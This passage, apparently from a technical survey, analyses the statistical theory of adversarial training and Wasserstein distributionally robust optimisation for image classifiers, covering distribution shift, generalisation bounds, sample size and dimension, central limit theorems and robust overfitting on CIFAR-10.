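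For the 0-1 loss, researchers could avoid this problem simply by publishing, for each network and test image, the shortest distance at which any attack has found an error. Anyone could then combine two such lists by taking the smaller distance for each image, and run the greedy procedure to get an upper bound on the accuracy for any p and any radius.

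## Statistical theory on unseen and shifted data

The equality R(ε) = V_∞(ε) relates two risks of the same nominal distribution. New data differ from the training sample because the sample is a finite draw from the true distribution and because that distribution may change. The DRO guarantee of adversarial training covers these differences only if the distribution of the new data lies in the W_∞ ball around the sample. Below, P is the true distribution, P_n is the empirical distribution of n training pairs, and a subscript gives the nominal distribution of a risk, as in R_P(ε).

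### Which shifts the ball contains

Suppose a new camera brightens every pixel by 5/255. Under the ℓ∞ norm every photograph moves by 5/255, so the new distribution lies in the W_∞ ball of radius 8/255 around the old one. For any network, the expected loss on the new photographs is then at most R_P(8/255). If the camera brightens every pixel by 10/255, the bound no longer applies.

The ball excludes rare but large changes. If one camera in a hundred breaks and sends static, no ordinary photograph lies within 8/255 of the new images, so the W_∞ distance exceeds 8/255 even though 99% of the data are unchanged. For a loss between 0 and 1 this does little harm, because 1% of the inputs can add at most 0.01 to the average. In general, if some plan moves all but a share s of the mass by at most ε and keeps its labels, then

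E_Q[ℓ] ≤ R_P(ε) + s.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few strange images can dominate its average.

Reweighting subgroups also usually moves the distribution outside the ball. Suppose 90% of the training photographs show daylight and 10% show night, but the split after deployment is 50/50. Although no individual photograph has changed, a transport plan must move 40% of the mass from day to night. If the two groups are at least a distance g apart, W_1 is at least 0.4g, W_2 at least 0.63g and W_∞ at least g. If a network errs on 5% of day images and 30% of night images without an attacker, and on 10% and 40% under attack, its adversarial risk on the old mixture is 13%, but its ordinary error on the new mixture is 17.5%.

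The exception is reweighting within a connected region, where mass can shift along a chain of short moves. García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, prove that if two distributions on such a region have densities that stay between positive bounds, the W_∞ distance between them is at most a constant times the largest difference between their densities. For example, if points are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the balance between the two halves shifts from 50/50 to 52/48, no point has to move by more than 0.02.

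A change in class shares puts the new data infinitely far from the old, but the designer can handle it without a Wasserstein ball. The adversarial risk is the average of the per-class risks, weighted by class share, so the designer can recompute it for any new shares.

These limits are consistent with the tests in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, where adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on newer CIFAR-10-style photographs. A new collection of photographs need not lie within an infinity-Wasserstein distance of 8/255 from the old one.

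### Which ball fits which threat

A cap on each input fits an attacker who must get every altered image past a human inspector, because leaving other images unchanged does not make an altered one less conspicuous. An attacker who submits a single image also cannot average the changes over other images. A W_2 ball can include changes large enough to alter an image's true label, which a small cap rules out.

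A cap on the average perturbation fits an attacker with limited total effort, such as a fraudster who can alter only a certain amount of data. This attacker has to see all the inputs before dividing that effort among them.

Sampling error also fits a cap on the average distance moved better. A random sample puts most of its mass close to the right place and a small share far from it. The appropriate radius therefore shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the radius for an attacker doesn't depend on how much data the designer collects. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, divide the earlier theory into work with a fixed radius and work with a radius that goes to zero.

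They also study a compromise in which moves up to ε carry no penalty and longer moves carry a growing one. An attacker then leaves the ε-ball only for a nearby point where the extra loss exceeds the penalty. If the loss is Lipschitz and the penalty for each extra unit of distance is at least the Lipschitz constant, the attacker gains nothing by leaving, and the objective is the same as in adversarial training.

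### The triangle argument

Staib and Jegelka offer a reason to expect robustness on unseen data when the true distribution P lies within W_p distance ε₁ of the sample P_n and a designer trains with DRO at radius ε₁ + ε₂.

1. Any distribution within ε₂ of P is within ε₁ + ε₂ of P_n, by the triangle inequality.
2. The largest expected loss over the ball of radius ε₂ around P is therefore at most the robust training loss.
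3. Since R_P(ε₂) is at most this largest loss, it is also at most the robust training loss.

For p = ∞, this is a guarantee for adversarial training itself, R_P(ε₂) ≤ R_{P_n}(ε₁ + ε₂). It is the poisoning bound with the true distribution in place of the clean data. The guarantee holds for networks of any size and requires no theory of how they learn, but it assumes that P is within ε₁ of the sample. Staib and Jegelka say that this assumption holds for large enough n because the sample converges weakly to P.

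For p = ∞, weak convergence does not guarantee convergence in Wasserstein distance. Suppose P puts half of the inputs at one point and half at another a distance g away, all with the same label. If a sample splits 52/48, 2% of its mass has to cross the gap to match P, so its W_∞ distance from P is g. Larger samples split more evenly but rarely exactly in half. The chance of an exact split is 8% with 100 inputs and 0.8% with 10,000.

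| Sample | Mass in the wrong place | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 split | 2% | 0.02g | 0.14g | g |
| Typical sample of 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.005g | 0.07g | g |
| Typical sample of 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.0005g | 0.02g | g |

The same happens when each cluster has some width. *On the rate of convergence of empirical measure in ∞-Wasserstein distance* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2018) gives an example where the data are spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Unless exactly half of the sample falls in each interval, W_∞ between the sample and the distribution is at least 1/3. The guarantee would then require training against an attacker who can move inputs from one interval to the other.

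Not letting mass change its label causes a worse failure, because it affects every p. If two classes are equally common but a sample splits 52/48, some mass would have to change its label, so W_p(P, P_n) is infinite. Bai and colleagues use the triangle argument for networks and cite convergence rates for W_p. But their distance also gives label changes an infinite cost, so those rates apply only if the class shares match exactly. They do match in CIFAR-10 if we assume the true classes are equally common, because its makers collected 6,000 images of each class.

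Both failures are cheap to repair for a loss between 0 and 1. Take any plan between P and P_n, and let s be the share of mass that it moves farther than ε₁ or to another label. For the rest, the ε₂-ball around the true input lies inside the (ε₁ + ε₂)-ball around its training input. Therefore

R_P(ε₂) ≤ R_{P_n}(ε₁ + ε₂) + s.

A 52/48 split adds only 0.02 to the bound, whether the mismatch is between clusters or between classes. The repair fails when s is large. Every fresh input with no training input within ε₁ counts towards s, and hardly any new photograph matches a training photograph to within 8/255 at every pixel, so for images s is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

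### Sample size and dimension

The underlying problem is that points in high-dimensional space are far apart. Richard Dudley proved that W_1(P, P_n) typically shrinks like n^{−1/d} when the data have d ≥ 3 dimensions, so halving the distance takes 2^d times as much data. Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin obtained the same rate for W_p when p is below d/2. Jonathan Weed and Francis Bach showed that d can be a measure of the dimension of the data, which may be much lower than the number of pixel values. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of this dimension of about 13 for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR-10.

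| Dimension d | n^{−1/d} for n = 50,000 | Growth in data needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 8 times |
| 13 (MNIST estimate) | 0.44 | 8,192 times |
| 26 (CIFAR-10 estimate) | 0.66 | 67 million times |
| 3,072 (pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image) | 0.996 | about 10^925 times |

The guarantee of Bai and colleagues holds with probability at least 1 − K exp(−K n ε₁^d), where K is a constant that depends on p and d. With d = 3,072, n = 50,000 and ε₁ = 8/255, the product n ε₁^d is below 10^−4,600, so the guarantee is meaningful only if K is extremely large.

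Convergence in W_∞ requires stronger assumptions, because a transport plan has to match almost all of the mass within the given distance. García Trillos and Slepčev assume a bounded, connected region with a regular boundary and a density between two positive bounds. With high probability, W_∞(P, P_n) is then at most a constant times (ln n / n)^{1/d} for d ≥ 3, and no faster rate is possible. The rate for finite p differs only in lacking the logarithm. Photographs do not meet these conditions, since almost every combination of pixel values is noise that no camera would produce.

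In one dimension, Liu, Liu and Lu show how W_∞ behaves between the cases of a connected region and one with a gap. If the density on the interval from 0 to 1 is at least λ everywhere, W_∞ shrinks like 1/(λ√n). If the density falls to zero at isolated points, in proportion to the k-th power of the distance from them, they prove only the rate (ln n / n)^{1/(2k+2)}. The exponent is 1/4 for k = 1 and falls towards zero as k grows and the nearly empty stretch around each point widens.

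Liu, Wang and colleagues let a second measure absorb the wrong shares. Their attacker first moves the data within a Wasserstein ball of radius ε and then reweights the result within a Kullback–Leibler budget γ. A 52/48 split uses only 0.0008 of that budget, however wide the gap. They prove that with high probability the adversarial risk R_P(ε) is at most the training loss with a slightly larger radius ε + σ. For p = 1, the bound is informative only if

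γn > m log(4/δ), with δ = σ / (D + 1),

where D is the diameter of the input space and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover it. They argue that m is moderate in practice because images have a low intrinsic dimension. But covering a 26-dimensional unit cube with ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1 takes 5^26 balls, about 1.5 × 10^18. With 50,000 images and their default γ = 0.1, the condition allows about 1,350.

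### Bounds that compare averages

The ball around the sample has to be so large because closeness in W_1 is a strong requirement. W_1(P, P_n) is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under P_n, over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. One such function is the distance from an input to the nearest training input. Its average is zero on the training sample and may be large on fresh data. To bound adversarial risk, the averages need to be close only for the worst-case losses of the models under consideration.

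The adversarial risk on a sample is the average of ℓ*(x, y), the worst loss in each ball. For a network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between this average and R_P(ε), and the bound does not depend on the dimension. With 10,000 test images and a loss between 0 and 1, R_P(ε) exceeds the test average by more than 0.0123 with probability at most 5%. This justifies measuring robust accuracy on a test set, provided the attack finds the worst points. A trained network depends on its training sample, so a bound based on the average over that sample has to hold for all the models that training might have produced.

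Khim and Loh prove such bounds in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the attacker lowers the score of the correct label by ε times the dual norm of θ at every input. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss of a shifted classifier, and the standard theory applies. Suppose all inputs have Euclidean length at most B, θ has Euclidean length at most M₂ and dual norm at most M, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

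R_P(ε) ≤ R_{P_n}(ε) + 2M₂B/√n + εM/√n + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The attacker raises the first term, the adversarial risk on the sample, and adds the third term to the sampling error. With n = 50,000, B = 1, M₂ = M = 10 and ε = 0.1, the third term is 0.0045, compared with 0.089 for the second, which is present even without an attacker. The bound can still depend on the dimension through M. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, M limits the sum of the absolute weights, which for 3,072 pixel values can be 55 times their Euclidean length, and the third term would then be 0.25.

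For neural networks, Khim and Loh strengthen the attacker by allowing a different perturbation for every path through the network, which yields an upper bound that also shrinks like 1/√n. But the bound contains the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, and ten layers with a norm of 5 give a factor of about ten million. They also compare their linear bound with the norm penalty that comes from a W_1 ball. When the classifier resists every attack on the sample, the penalty remains, but the term in their bound that measures the effect of attacking the sample vanishes. They conclude that DRO is, in that case, a conservative way to train against a pointwise adversary.

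### Bounds for Wasserstein DRO

The robust training loss can also bound the true risk when P lies outside the ball. For a linear model, DRO over a W_1 ball adds ε times a norm of the weights to the training loss. The sampling error of the average loss is also roughly proportional to the size of the weights, and it shrinks like 1/√n. A radius of order 1/√n therefore makes the penalty at least as large as the sampling error in any dimension. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for all regression coefficients at once.

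*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) extended the result to general classes of smooth models, and *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extended it to networks with ReLU activations. Le and Malick prove that, with high probability, the robust training loss is at least the true expected loss for every model in the family if the transport budget ε^p exceeds α/√n. For p = 2, the radius ε can therefore shrink like n^{−1/4}. The theorem requires a compact input space and a continuous loss and transport cost.

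The theorem is not very informative for large networks because its constant α is too large. α is at least 48 times the largest loss times a measure of the family's complexity, which grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If a family with ten million parameters had a complexity equal to the square root of that number, and losses up to 1, the budget for 50,000 images would have to exceed 670. The ℓ∞ distance between two images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is at most 1. Le and Malick point out that both of their bounds become vacuous when the radius is too large.

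The theorem also does not cover adversarial training, because the theorem requires a finite, continuous transport cost. The cost that defines the W_∞ ball is zero up to distance ε and infinite beyond it.

Birrell and Shen cover that cost. They assume the loss is bounded, Lipschitz in the input, and not too complex as a function of the model. Under these assumptions, the lowest adversarial risk the family can achieve on the sample is close to the lowest it can achieve on P. They also prove that a model that nearly minimises the sample's adversarial risk nearly minimises R_P(ε). Their error terms do not depend on ε, whereas an earlier bound for Wasserstein balls grew without limit as the radius shrank.

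If the losses of two models differ by at most η at every input, their largest losses over any ball also differ by at most η. A finite list of models that approximates the whole family for the ordinary loss therefore approximates it equally well for the worst-case loss. When complexity is measured by the size of this list, adversarial training needs no more data than ordinary training. This measure is crude for deep networks because the list must match every model at every possible input. The theorem also assumes that training nearly minimizes the exact adversarial risk on the sample, which approximate attacks cannot confirm.

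Birrell and Shen prove similar bounds for classifiers when the attacker can also reweight the examples. This extends the theory towards shifts between subgroups, which a small Wasserstein ball alone does not cover.

### Central limit theorems

The bounds above only limit the size of the sampling error, whereas a central limit theorem describes its distribution. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, by Jakwang Kim and Dohyun Kwon (September 2026), proves two such theorems for the lowest risk that any classifier can achieve against an attacker subject to a transport cost. As the sample size n grows, √n times the difference between this risk on the sample and the expected value of that sample risk approaches a normal distribution.

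The expected value on a sample can differ from the value on P, so this theorem alone gives no confidence interval for the true risk. Kim and Kwon remove this bias by adding random noise to the inputs, and their second theorem compares the noisy sample with the noisy true distribution. Both theorems require the dual problem to have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes whose inputs have densities and connected supports, if the best attack does not make the classes completely indistinguishable.

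The theorems apply to smooth costs such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. They do not apply to the W_∞ cost, because the optimal adversarial risk can jump when the data barely change. In Kim and Kwon's example, three equally common classes lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the plane, and the attacker can move an input by 1 in the ℓ1 norm. The attacker can move all three classes to the origin, making them indistinguishable, so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If the third class shifts even slightly to the left, the attacker can no longer make it overlap with either of the others, and the lowest possible risk drops to 1/3.

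Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the best classifier for the sample does on P. The bound is proportional to W_1(P, P_n), where changing a label has a finite cost, so it shrinks like n^{−1/d} for d ≥ 3. The rate is slow again because they allow every measurable classifier. Without restrictions on the model, for any sample whose classes lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier has zero adversarial risk on that sample, regardless of how P behaves between the training points.

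### Robust overfitting

Leslie Rice and co-workers reported in 2020 that accuracy under attack on test images starts to fall partway through adversarial training, even as the loss on the training images keeps falling. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured this drop for four methods, including an earlier one by Amine Bennouna and co-workers that adds reweighting to adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and attacked the test images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

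| Training method | Clean accuracy | Best accuracy under attack | Final accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training with reweighting | 84.0% | 51.2% | 47.3% |
| Wasserstein DRO with reweighting | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

Wasserstein DRO lost 6.6 points to overfitting and adversarial training lost 7.8, so a ball around the sample does little to prevent it. Adding a Kullback–Leibler budget, which allows the sample to be reweighted, cut these losses to 3.4 and 3.9 points. On a larger network, both methods lost 6.8 points without reweighting, while Wasserstein DRO lost 2.6 and adversarial training 4.0 with it. Under AutoAttack, the final ResNet-18 networks had 41.6% accuracy with adversarial training and 42.8% with Wasserstein DRO. Reweighting raised these figures to 42.0% and 44.1%.

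These figures compare two stages of training on the same test images. To measure the gap between training and test accuracy, one would also have to attack each network on its training images.

Stopping early works better than running any of the methods to the end. Adversarial training keeps 52.9% at its best point, compared with 48.6% for Wasserstein DRO with reweighting after 200 passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose the best point using the test images, which somewhat inflates the 52.9%, but Rice and co-workers had found that the usual remedies for overfitting do not improve on early stopping.
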